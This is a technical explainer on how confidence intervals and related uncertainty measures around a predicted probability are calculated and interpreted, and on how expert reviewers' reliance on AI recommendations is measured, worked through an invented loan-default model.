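# Confidence intervals and counterfactual explanations for experts who review AI recommendations

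## What does an expert reviewer have to judge?

An expert reviewer is a trained person, such as a clinician, loan underwriter, judge or security analyst, who sees an AI system's recommendation on a case and decides whether to follow it. Models make mistakes, so the reviewer needs some indication of how far to trust a particular recommendation. Two of the displays that developers offer for this purpose are uncertainty intervals and counterfactual explanations. An uncertainty interval gives a lower and an upper value around the model's estimate to show how far off the estimate could be. A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the case that would have changed the model's output. Both can also go into the record of the decision, where they affect audit traceability, the ability of a later examiner to reconstruct what the system recommended and what the reviewer saw and did.

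Most of what researchers know about how people review AI recommendations comes from experiments in which people make decisions with AI advice. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys these experiments, whose tasks range from approving loans, deciding bail and checking images for cancer to estimating the number of jellybeans in a picture. Artificial tasks are easy to run with lay people, but Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real applications.

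### From a case to a recommendation

An AI recommendation usually involves two steps. The model predicts the probability of an outcome from the facts of the case, and a decision threshold then converts that probability into an action. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts the probability of breast cancer from test results and family history, with a threshold that sorts patients into high and low risk.

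An invented loan model, with only two inputs, makes the steps easy to follow:

z = −1.0 + 4.0 × (debt-to-income ratio) − 0.5 × (years in job)

Here z is the log-odds of default, that is, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the borrower defaults. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). More debt pushes the probability up and a longer time in the job pushes it down. Take an applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 0.45 and 2 years in the job. Then z = −1.0 + 1.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, and the predicted probability of default is 0.45. (That the ratio and the probability are both 0.45 is a coincidence.)

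The system recommends refusal when the estimated probability of default is 0.30 or above, so it recommends refusing this applicant, and an underwriter reviews the case. The model estimates that the applicant is more likely to repay than to default, but refusal can still be sensible because a lender typically loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. The lender sets the threshold separately from the model to reflect that trade-off.

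The underwriter's screen shows the word "refuse" and the number 0.45. An uncertainty interval would show how precise the 0.45 is, for instance whether the lender's data are consistent with a true figure below 0.30. The underwriter could learn what the refusal depends on from a counterfactual explanation, such as how much lower the applicant's debt would have to be for the model to recommend approval.

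### What the number means

A reviewer can take a predicted probability at face value only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. About 30% of the applicants to whom a well-calibrated model assigns 0.30 default. Poor calibration matters most near the threshold. If the model systematically overstates risk, so that applicants with a displayed probability of 0.32 default only 25% of the time, the system will recommend refusing people whom the lender's own policy would accept.

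Calibration is a property of groups of cases, and Bhatt and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. Suppose 20% of all borrowers default and the model outputs 0.20 for every borrower. Its probabilities match the default rate exactly, but they don't help the lender tell which borrowers are more likely to default.

Even with good calibration, the underwriter faces two kinds of uncertainty about the applicant at 0.45. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the true probability were known. If 0.45 is exactly right, this applicant may still default or repay, and the 0.45 already includes that uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the probability itself. The coefficients −1.0, 4.0 and −0.5 are estimates from the lender's past loans. If few past borrowers combined high debt with a short time in the job,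 quite different coefficients would fit those loans about as well, and the true probability for this applicant might be 0.30 or 0.60. Data from more loans of that kind would narrow the range. Bhatt and colleagues also count uncertainty about the form of the model as epistemic, for example when a straight-line formula is used for a curved relationship.

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce it. Suppose the lender started recording savings. The applicants at 0.45 might then split into two equal groups, one defaulting at a rate of 0.20 and the other at 0.70. An underwriter who can see an applicant's savings therefore has information that no interval around 0.45 can provide, which is one of the better reasons to have an expert review the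 case.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that dividing uncertainty into these two kinds is too simple for machine learning, and that researchers use the same two words for several distinct mathematical quantities. It shows that the most popular formula for the epistemic part only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that the estimate can be poor. The plain definitions above still work well enough for a loan that ends in either default or repayment. But a figure labeled "epistemic uncertainty" means little unless its makers also state how they computed it.

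Many systems show a confidence score, a single number meant to indicate how likely the model's output is to be correct. Developers usually derive it from the predicted probability and put no interval around it, so reviewers can't tell from the score whether it is based on thousands of similar cases or a dozen.

### Four ways to respond to advice

The reviewer either accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the recommendation is either right or wrong. That gives four possibilities:

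| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) trace the two errors to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

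The four cells describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, which is why *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. If a questionnaire finds more trust after a new display is introduced, it is therefore still unclear which of the four cells has grown.

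In practice, too, people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps: alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation of that answer. The AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

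Agreement with the AI looks like a harder measure, since anyone can count it. The trouble is that the "accepts" column of the table contains one good cell and one bad one. Schoeffer and colleagues work through a case with ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right on seven of them. The reviewer follows the AI seven times out of ten. The final result can still be anything from perfect to worse than a coin toss:

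| Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

Accuracy of the final decisions is better evidence than agreement, but it can also mislead. If seven of ten recommendations are correct, a reviewer who picks seven at random to follow will average 5.8 correct decisions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). If that reviewer is persuaded to accept all ten, the average rises to 7, even though the reviewer has become no better at spotting errors and has stopped looking for them.

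In a recent experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding natural-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. A lender or hospital that pays for human review to catch errors needs to know how often reviewers override wrong recommendations, which the overall rate does not show.

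### Better measures, and their limits

Splitting the results by whether the advice was right is a large improvement. It still leaves a gap, because people often agree with an AI simply because they had already reached the same conclusion. If the underwriter would have refused the applicant anyway, the acceptance shows nothing about the model's influence. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for a judgement before the advice appears and another one after it, and compute two rates:

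- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held to the right answer.

In a test of this, 200 online participants had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no change. These participants erred mostly by ignoring good advice, and the highlights reduced that error a little without making them measurably more likely to follow bad advice. A log of final decisions alone could not support either conclusion.

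Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking for a first judgement because many real workplaces have no such step, and because people may cling to their first guess once they have committed to it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definitions can contradict each other. In an invented set of 100 cases, the AI is right on 70 and wrong on 30. The reviewer accepts 60 of the right recommendations and rejects 10, and accepts 25 of the wrong ones and rejects 5. The reviewer therefore makes 65 correct decisions. Accepting every recommendation would have given 70, so it seems the reviewer should rely on the AI more. But 25 of the reviewer's 35 errors come from following wrong advice, which the table above labels overreliance and which seems to call for relying on the AI less.

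Guo and colleagues separate how often someone follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person adopts the AI's recommendation when their own judgement differs from it. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Following the AI too often or too seldom causes what they call reliance loss, while following it at the right rate but on the wrong cases causes discrimination loss. The distinction matters in practice because a training session on the model's overall accuracy might fix the rate, but choosing the right cases requires information that differs from case to case. Confidence intervals and counterfactual explanations at least provide that type of information.

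Few studies have reached this level of detail, and even fewer have done so with experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what participants did. Twenty of them used lay people or crowd workers. This is a serious limitation for anyone designing a tool for underwriters or radiologists, who may know things the model doesn't and have habits that crowd workers lack.

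All of these measures assume that someone knows whether the advice was right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two loan applicants with identical inputs and identical recommendations, one of whom later defaults while the other repays. Judged by outcome, following the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although nobody could have told the two apart. The problem is sharper for the applicant at 0.45. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 55 of every 100 such applicants would have repaid, though a lender that refuses them never learns which ones. Grading by outcome therefore marks most of these refusals as wrong, even when the lender's threshold makes refusal the better policy.

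Fok and Weld prefer to grade the reviewer's strategy. They consider reliance appropriate when the reviewer accepts the advice in cases where the AI can be expected to do better than the reviewer would alone. This standard fits what the underwriter can know when deciding, but forming that expectation is difficult. A reviewer who misjudges their own accuracy, or the model's, can follow the strategy and still make the results worse. For the applicant at 0.45, the underwriter has to judge whether the model's two inputs are a better guide to this loan than everything else in the file.

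## How is an interval around a predicted probability calculated?

Most uncertainty intervals measure how much an estimate, such as the loan model's 0.45, would change if the lender had happened to have a different set of past loans. The methods for computing them depend on different assumptions, and the "95%" beside an interval doesn't always mean the same thing.

Many tools show no interval. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) compares two tools that doctors use for patients with traumatic brain injury. CRASH shows a 95% interval beside each estimated risk, while IMPACT shows only the estimate.

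### The standard error of the log-odds

For a logistic regression like the loan model, the interval takes a few lines of arithmetic. Besides the coefficients, the fitting software produces a covariance matrix. This table holds the variance of each coefficient, which measures how uncertain it is, and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far their errors go together. The software gets the matrix by inverting the Fisher information, a measure of how tightly the data pin down the coefficients:

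I = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢ′

The sum is over the past loans, xᵢ is the list of inputs for loan i (with a 1 in front for the constant term), and pᵢ is that loan's probability of default. The true probabilities are unknown, so software packages use the fitted ones instead, as *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) notes.

Suppose the loan model's constant, debt coefficient and job coefficient have variances of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.01. The constant has a covariance of −0.19 with the debt coefficient and −0.015 with the job coefficient, and the remaining covariance is zero. For the applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45 and 2 years in the job, the variance of the log-odds z is

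0.20 + 0.45² × 0.40 + 2² × 0.01 + 2 × 0.45 × (−0.19) + 2 × 2 × (−0.015) = 0.09

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z = −0.2, from −0.788 to 0.388. Converting both ends back to probabilities gives an interval from 0.31 to 0.60.

The negative covariances narrow the interval considerably. Samples that give a high constant tend to give a low debt coefficient, so the two errors partly cancel. Leaving the covariances out would raise the variance to 0.321 and widen the interval to 0.21–0.71. Others therefore can't reproduce the interval if a developer publishes only the standard error of each coefficient.

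Calculating the interval in log-odds and then converting it to probabilities keeps both ends between 0 and 1, but usually leaves them at unequal distances from the predicted probability. Riley and colleagues show the CRASH output for a hypothetical 54-year-old whose risk of death or severe disability within six months is 0.59, with an interval of 0.477 to 0.693. The lower end is slightly further from 0.59 than the upper end. In log-odds, the interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.81, and its midpoint, 0.36, converts back to 0.59.

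A standard error of 0.3 in log-odds means little to most underwriters. *Effective sample size* (2023) proposes restating it as the number of patients with identical inputs one would need to observe for their outcome rate to be as precise as the model's estimate. For the loan applicant, the variance of the estimated probability is roughly [p(1 − p)]² × 0.09, and the variance of a default rate among n borrowers with identical inputs is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives n = 1/(0.2475 × 0.09), or about 45. The lender may have thousands of loans on file, but its estimate for this applicant is about as precise as a default rate from 45 such borrowers.

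If the formula is correct and the sample is large, about 95% of intervals computed this way from repeated samples will contain the true probability for an applicant with these inputs. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) traces this interpretation to the statistician Jerzy Neyman and stresses that the 95% describes the procedure. It is not the chance that this applicant's true probability lies between 0.31 and 0.60.

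The condition about the formula is hard to meet. If default risk barely changes with debt up to a ratio of 0.5 and then climbs steeply, a straight line in debt is wrong, and more data will only narrow the interval around a wrong probability. The covariance matrix also does not account for what the developer did before the final fit. A developer who tried twenty inputs and kept the best two gets the same matrix as one who chose those two in advance.

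### Refitting the model on resampled data

Bootstrapping can include those earlier steps, and it works for any type of model. It treats the lender's own data as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw past loans at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some loans will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the entire model-building process on the new sample, including any selection of inputs.
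3. Use the resulting model to compute the applicant's probability of default.
4. Do this 1,000 times or so, then sort the probabilities and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* recommends the same percentiles and requires repeating the original development process exactly in each sample. This can make a large difference to the intervals. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, cite early work by Altman and Andersen on a model that selected its inputs step by step. In that work, bootstrap intervals for each person's risk were markedly wider than those derived from the final model alone.

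Riley and Collins also ran a simulation in which they knew the true risks and could draw fresh samples from the population. Bootstrapping imitates this sampling. They built 1,000 models, each from a new sample of 100 people, and applied them all to one person whose true risk was about 0.5. The estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. Even with 5,000 people per model, estimates for a person with a risk of 0.5 varied by about 0.1 either way.

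Riley and colleagues built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. Both were logistic regressions with the same eight candidate inputs and a lasso penalty, which shrinks coefficients toward zero to reduce overfitting. One used all 40,830 patients in a large trial dataset, of whom 2,851 died. The other used a random 500 of them, of whom 35 died. They then refitted each model on 10,000 bootstrap samples and compared the results for the same five people. The estimates from the 500-patient model were far less stable. For one person, it estimated a risk of 0.24, with an interval of about 0.08 to 0.58. A doctor who saw only the 0.24 could not tell that it came from a dataset with 35 deaths.

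For a plain logistic regression and a large sample, the bootstrap interval has roughly the same guarantee as the standard-error interval. Penalized and more complex models have no such general guarantee. The lasso, for example, is designed to shrink coefficients toward zero, and refitting shows how much the estimates vary but not how far the penalty has moved them all in one direction. Riley and colleagues similarly point out that if the development process produces poorly calibrated estimates, the interval only describes the spread of those estimates. Refitting can also take a lot of computation. A thousand refits of a two-input regression take seconds, but few developers have the computing resources to refit a large neural network a thousand times.

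### The Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients that describes what the developer considers plausible before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution. The posterior for logistic regression has no simple formula, so software draws thousands of sets of coefficients from it and computes the applicant's probability with each set. It then reports the range that holds the middle 95% of these probabilities, which is called a credible interval.

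A shortcut for a single applicant shows how the prior changes the estimate and its interval. Suppose that, before looking at its own loans, the lender expected similar applicants to have log-odds of about −0.8 (a probability of 0.31), with a standard deviation of 0.6. Its own loans give −0.2, with a standard error of 0.3. If both distributions are normal, each is weighted in proportion to one over its variance, so the data count four times as much as the prior. The posterior mean is 0.2 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.32, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.27. In probabilities, the estimate drops from 0.45 to 0.42 and the interval becomes 0.30 to 0.55.

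This interval does support the statement most people want to make, which is that, given the model, the prior and the data, there is a 95% probability that the applicant's true probability of default lies between 0.30 and 0.55. But a different prior would have given a different interval, and intervals based on a badly mistaken prior could miss the true probability far more than 5% of the time. With plenty of data, the prior has little effect and the interval is close to the standard-error interval.

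Riley and colleagues describe a study by Fanconi and colleagues that used this approach to estimate which cancer patients would need acute care after starting chemotherapy. The posterior distributions were wider for Black patients than for Asian patients, white patients or those of other ethnic groups. A single figure for the model's accuracy would not have shown that difference.

### A band around the calibration curve

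The three methods above require the covariance matrix, the bootstrap models, the posterior draws, or the original data from the model's developer. Hospitals and lenders that buy a model usually get only its point estimates. They can compare those estimates with outcomes in their own data by plotting a calibration curve, a smooth curve of the observed frequency of the outcome against the predicted probability, with a confidence band around it.

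To get an interval for a case, the reviewer finds its predicted probability on the horizontal axis and reads off the band above it. In an evaluation of a breast cancer model that Riley and colleagues reproduce, the band at a predicted recurrence risk of 0.80 runs from 0.78 to 1.00. At a predicted risk of 0.20, it runs from about 0.25 to 0.45, entirely above the prediction. This could be due to chance, or the model could be underestimating risk for such patients. None of the earlier methods would have shown this discrepancy, because they don't compare the model's predictions with new outcomes.

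The drawback is that the band depends only on the predicted probability and not on the individual's inputs. An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.20 who has just started a job also gets z = −1.0 + 0.8 − 0 = −0.2, and so a probability of 0.45. The calibration plot gives both applicants the same interval. With the covariance matrix above, the applicant who has just started a job has a standard error of 0.37 and an interval of 0.28 to 0.63, while the other applicant's interval is 0.31 to 0.60. The band can also hide real differences in risk. If savings would split the applicants at 0.45 into a safer and a riskier group, a narrow band around 0.45 would be correct for their average risk but wrong for each applicant. Riley and colleagues suggest drawing separate curves for subgroups, though each curve then rests on fewer cases and has a wider band.

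The band's reliability depends on how the analyst drew it. Smoothing methods rely on assumptions about the curve's shape. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) presents bands that require only that the curve never falls, meaning that people with higher predictions are at least as likely to have the outcome. The bands' coverage guarantee holds for samples of any size.

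Grouping the predictions into bins requires even fewer assumptions. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, derive intervals for the outcome rate in each bin that are valid for any population, as long as the cases are drawn from it independently. A simple version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed rate is likely to be from the true rate. Suppose that 400 past borrowers had predictions between 0.40 and 0.50, and 180 of them defaulted, a rate of 0.45. The margin at 95% is √(ln 40 / 800) = 0.07, so the interval is 0.38 to 0.52. This interval is for the default rate across the whole bin, not for a particular borrower or a smaller group within it.

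### Venn-Abers prediction

Venn-Abers prediction also uses past outcomes to correct a model's scores, but it gives each new case two corrected probabilities. Vovk and Petej introduced the method in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2014). Their original version is slow because it retrains the model for every new case. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) describes the more practical inductive version, which trains the model once and sets aside some past cases for calibration.

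The correction comes from isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls. The method puts the cases in order of score and gives each a fitted value equal to its label, 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Wherever a fitted value is higher than the next one, the method merges the two cases into a block and gives the block the average of its labels. It keeps merging neighboring blocks in this way until the values never fall.

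Suppose the lender has set aside six past loans, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. Their labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means default. A new applicant has a score of 0.65. Nobody knows yet whether this applicant will default, so the method runs isotonic regression twice, once with the new label set to 0 and once with it set to 1:

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | **0.65 (new)** | 0.7 | 0.9 |
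|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, new case set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | **1/3** | 1 | 1 |
| Labels, new case set to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | **1** | 1 | 1 |

If the new loan at 0.65 is labeled 0, the default at 0.5, labeled 1, is followed by two loans labeled 0, at 0.6 and 0.65. Averaging the first two labels gives 1/2, which is still higher than the third label, so all three are merged and their average is 1/3. If the new loan is labeled 1, only the loans at 0.5 and 0.6 are merged, and the new loan keeps its value of 1. Therefore p₀ = 1/3 and p₁ = 1, and the interval is 0.33 to 1.

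The interval is this wide because one invented label has a lot of influence among seven cases. With more calibration data, the two values usually get closer together. *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (Johansson, Löfström and Sönströd, 2023) applied the method to a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained to predict machine failures from a dataset of 10,000 records. One machine with a raw score of 0.92 got an interval of 0.97 to 1.00, and another with a raw score of 0.46 got 0.41 to 0.70. The score of 0.92 lies outside its interval because the method corrects the score as well as putting a range around it.

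When a system needs a single number, Vovk and Petej suggest

p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁)

which gives 1/(1 − 1/3 + 1) = 0.6 for the new applicant. They chose this value to limit the worst case under log loss, a standard penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. If the applicant repays, 0.6 costs ln[(2/3)/0.4] = 0.51 more than p₀ would have. If the applicant defaults, it costs ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 more than p₁ would have. Any other value does worse in one of the two cases.

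These merged estimates do fairly well in practice. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five calibration methods on 21 types of classifier. Venn-Abers reduced log loss the most on average, by 14.17%, but it improved only 63.2% of individual results, and some of the strongest models seldom benefited. These results are for the merged estimate and don't show how good the interval around it is.

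### Does a Venn-Abers interval contain the true probability?

Some papers claim that the interval always contains the true probability. *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Yapicioglu and colleagues, 2024) argues that it "must contain the true probability" because it includes the well-calibrated estimate for each possible label, and one of the two labels must be correct. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), a paper on a software library, likewise describes Venn predictions as guaranteed to contain the conditional probability.

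Vovk and Petej proved a weaker guarantee. If the past cases and the new case are independent draws from the same population, one of the two values is perfectly calibrated. It is p₁ if the outcome occurs and p₀ if it doesn't, so a reviewer can't tell which value is calibrated before knowing whether the outcome occurs.

This implies little about an individual. For example, Vovk and Petej mention a very crude predictor that ignores the inputs. If k of l past borrowers defaulted, it outputs k/(l + 1) and (k + 1)/(l + 1) for everybody, as Venn-Abers does when the model gives every case the same score. With 200 defaults among 999 past loans, each new applicant gets an interval of 0.200 to 0.201.

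The theorem holds for this predictor because, when the new loan is added to the 999 old ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. If 201 of the 1,000 are defaults, the chance that the new loan is one of them is exactly 0.201. But an applicant whose true probability of default is 0.05 and one whose true probability is 0.60 both get the interval 0.200 to 0.201, which contains neither probability.

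The interval also fails if "true probability" means something looser, such as the true default rate among everyone with the same score. Suppose that rate is 0.20. The number of defaults in a sample of 999 varies with a standard deviation of about 13, so the observed rate is typically off by around 0.013, but the interval is only 0.001 wide. It contains 0.20 only when the sample includes 199 or 200 defaults, which happens about 6% of the time. Gupta and colleagues make this argument more generally. The width of such an interval often shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the error in estimating a rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. They suspect that a valid interval would need an extra margin roughly proportional to 1/√n, and they proved a result of this kind for simple bins.

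According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the usual informal reading is that some perfectly calibrated value lies within the interval. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) also describes the interval as containing a calibrated prediction, and Johansson and colleagues state that one of the output probabilities is valid if the data are independent draws from one population. In *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, van der Laan and Alaa (2025) add that the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration datasets, not necessarily for the one the developer has. They also point out that if every case had its own bin, the interval would always be 0 to 1. That range would be useless, even though it contains a calibrated value, namely the outcome itself.

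So a Venn-Abers interval has no confidence level, and a screen that labels one "95%" is wrong. The width can still be informative. A wide interval shows that one extra case would change the corrected probability a lot, which usually means that few calibration cases have similar scores. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the width this way for patients with Parkinson's disease. Its system predicts whether a patient's medication needs changing, then uses the width of that prediction's Venn-Abers interval to widen or narrow a separate interval for the size of the change. The paper calls the width a "rigorous proxy" for the stability of the decision. "Useful" would be easier to defend, since the crude predictor above gives a width of 0.001 to applicants it has no information about.

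Developers should also check which version their software runs. Vovk and Petej defined a simplified version that saves time by scoring cases with a model trained on those same cases. It did about as well as the full version in their experiments, but they showed that it can violate even the weaker guarantee.

### The limit on intervals without assumptions

Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that an interval for the individual's own probability can be valid for any population, with no assumption about the formula or the prior. However, such intervals are nearly useless for uncertain outcomes, as the same paper proved.

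Barber showed that any interval guaranteed to contain the true probability 95% of the time, whatever the population, must also contain the outcome itself at least 95% of the time. The outcome is always 0 or 1, so the interval must include 0 or 1 at least 95% of the time. This result applies when any exact combination of inputs is very unlikely to recur, as with precisely measured incomes or blood pressures.

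Two imaginary populations of borrowers show why. In one, every borrower has a 0.45 probability of default. In the other, 45% of borrowers are certain to default and the rest are certain to repay, with no regular difference in inputs between the two types. If no two borrowers have identical inputs, the lender sees only one outcome for each combination of inputs, and the data from the two populations look the same. A method that has to work in the second population must give intervals that reach 0 or 1, so it must also do so in the first.

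Barber also calculated the smallest possible average width. If everyone has the same true probability t, no higher than 0.5, and the permitted error rate α is smaller than t, the minimum is 1 − α/(2t). When t is 0.45, a 95% interval must average at least 1 − 0.05/0.90 = 0.94 wide. When t is 0.5, a 90% interval must average at least 0.90. This minimum doesn't depend on the number of past cases, so collecting more loans doesn't reduce it. Barber constructed a method that comes close to the minimum when the true probabilities can be learned from data.

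A narrow interval therefore requires either an assumption about the formula or a broader group of people. The standard-error and Bayesian intervals describe people with the applicant's exact inputs, but they assume that the formula is right. The binned intervals of Gupta and colleagues don't make that assumption, but they cover only the average for a group. Barber's result would not apply to a lender that reduced its inputs to a few categories, such as three bands of debt and three of job length, because the same combinations would recur. However, the lender's intervals would describe everyone in a category, including people who differ in ways that affect whether they repay.

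### What the intervals leave out

Even a correctly calculated interval usually covers only the uncertainty from having a limited sample. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much uncertainty this leaves out, using models that estimate whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. They combined 33 modeling approaches, 6 ways of measuring inputs and handling missing values, and training data from 3 hospitals into 594 scenarios. They trained models on 100 random samples for each scenario and applied all 59,400 models to the same 100 patients. They then repeated this with larger training samples drawn from synthetic data modeled on the real patients.

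When only the random sample varied, the middle 95% of the estimates for a patient spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients, and 0.04 with 10,000. When the modeling approach, the measurements and the hospital varied too, the average span at 10,000 patients was 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99. The estimates varied this much even though the models were on average about equally good at telling malignant tumors from benign ones. A standard-error or bootstrap interval from the largest samples would have been reassuringly narrow because it would have missed most of this variation. The 0.39 isn't a confidence interval, because it depends on which variations the researchers chose to include, and a hospital that trains a model on its own patients avoids some of them. It also leaves out variation in the choice of inputs, since all the models used the same six and real developers would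 disagree about which to use.

A change in the population causes a similar problem. Suppose the lender collects data on nine times as many loans and cuts the standard error for the applicant from 0.3 to 0.1, which narrows the interval from 0.31–0.60 to 0.40–0.50. Then a recession adds 0.5 to everyone's log-odds of default. The applicant's true probability is now 0.57, which is outside the new interval but inside the old one.

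Statisticians can correct for some changes. If the mix of applicants shifts but people with the same inputs default as often as before, Gupta and colleagues show how to give more weight to past cases that resemble the new population. In a simulation, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.023 for the uncorrected model, 0.047 after ordinary calibration on the old population, and 0.017 after weighted calibration. The correction requires data on the new applicants' inputs, and it doesn't work if a recession makes the same people more likely to default.

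Lenders' past cases also differ from their new applicants from the start, because lenders learn outcomes only for the loans they make. An applicant at 0.45 is well above the threshold for refusal, so an underwriter probably approved past borrowers with similar inputs for some reason that the model doesn't record. Those borrowers may have been better risks than this applicant. Both Venn-Abers and the binned intervals assume that old and new cases come from the same population, and Manokhin and Grønhaug point out that nobody can confirm this with real data.

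Errors in the recorded outcomes are even harder to notice. If the true probability of default for a group of borrowers is 0.50, but the lender's records show one in ten of the defaults as repaid, the recorded default rate will be about 0.45. Every method in this section will then produce an interval around 0.45, and more data with the same errors will narrow that interval.

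## What does the interval say about one case, and should it change the decision?

Even if the loan model has none of these faults and the interval of 0.31 to 0.60 around the applicant's 0.45 is correct, it is unclear what the interval describes. The applicant will either default or repay, and statisticians disagree about whether a single person has a probability of defaulting at all. The underwriter also needs to know whether a wide interval is a reason to decide differently. Both issues came up in a long dispute about violent offenders.

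### Can an interval contain one person's probability?

Some courts hear evidence from scoring tools that estimate whether an offender will be violent again. One such tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, sorts offenders into nine categories by score. Researchers followed up 116 offenders in the fifth category, and 41 of them committed another violent act, a proportion of 0.35.

In 2007 the psychologists Hart, Michie and Cooke argued that such figures are almost meaningless for an individual. They used a formula for a 95% interval around a proportion that Wilson had published in 1927:

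[θ + z²/(2n) ± z√(θ(1 − θ)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here θ is the observed proportion, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96. With θ = 0.35 and n = 116, the interval is 0.27 to 0.44, which they presented as the margin of error for the group. For an individual, they kept θ at 0.35 and set n to 1, which gave an interval of 0.03 to 0.91.

Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, explain why this calculation fails. The calculation describes a sample in which 0.35 of one person reoffended. In a real sample of one, the formula gives an interval of 0.21 to 1 if the person reoffends and 0 to 0.79 if they don't. If the true risk is 0.20, the interval misses it whenever the person reoffends, so the supposed 95% interval contains the true risk only 80% of the time. More importantly, the formula gives an interval for a group's risk, whatever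 the value of n.

Hart, Michie and Cooke imagined a card player who wins unless the dealer turns over a diamond. For a single deal, their method gives a 75% chance of winning with an interval of 12% to 99%. But Mossman (2015) points out in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* that the player knows exactly three quarters of the deck are not diamonds. There is no uncertainty about the 75%, even though the player can't be confident of winning. The method mixes up aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

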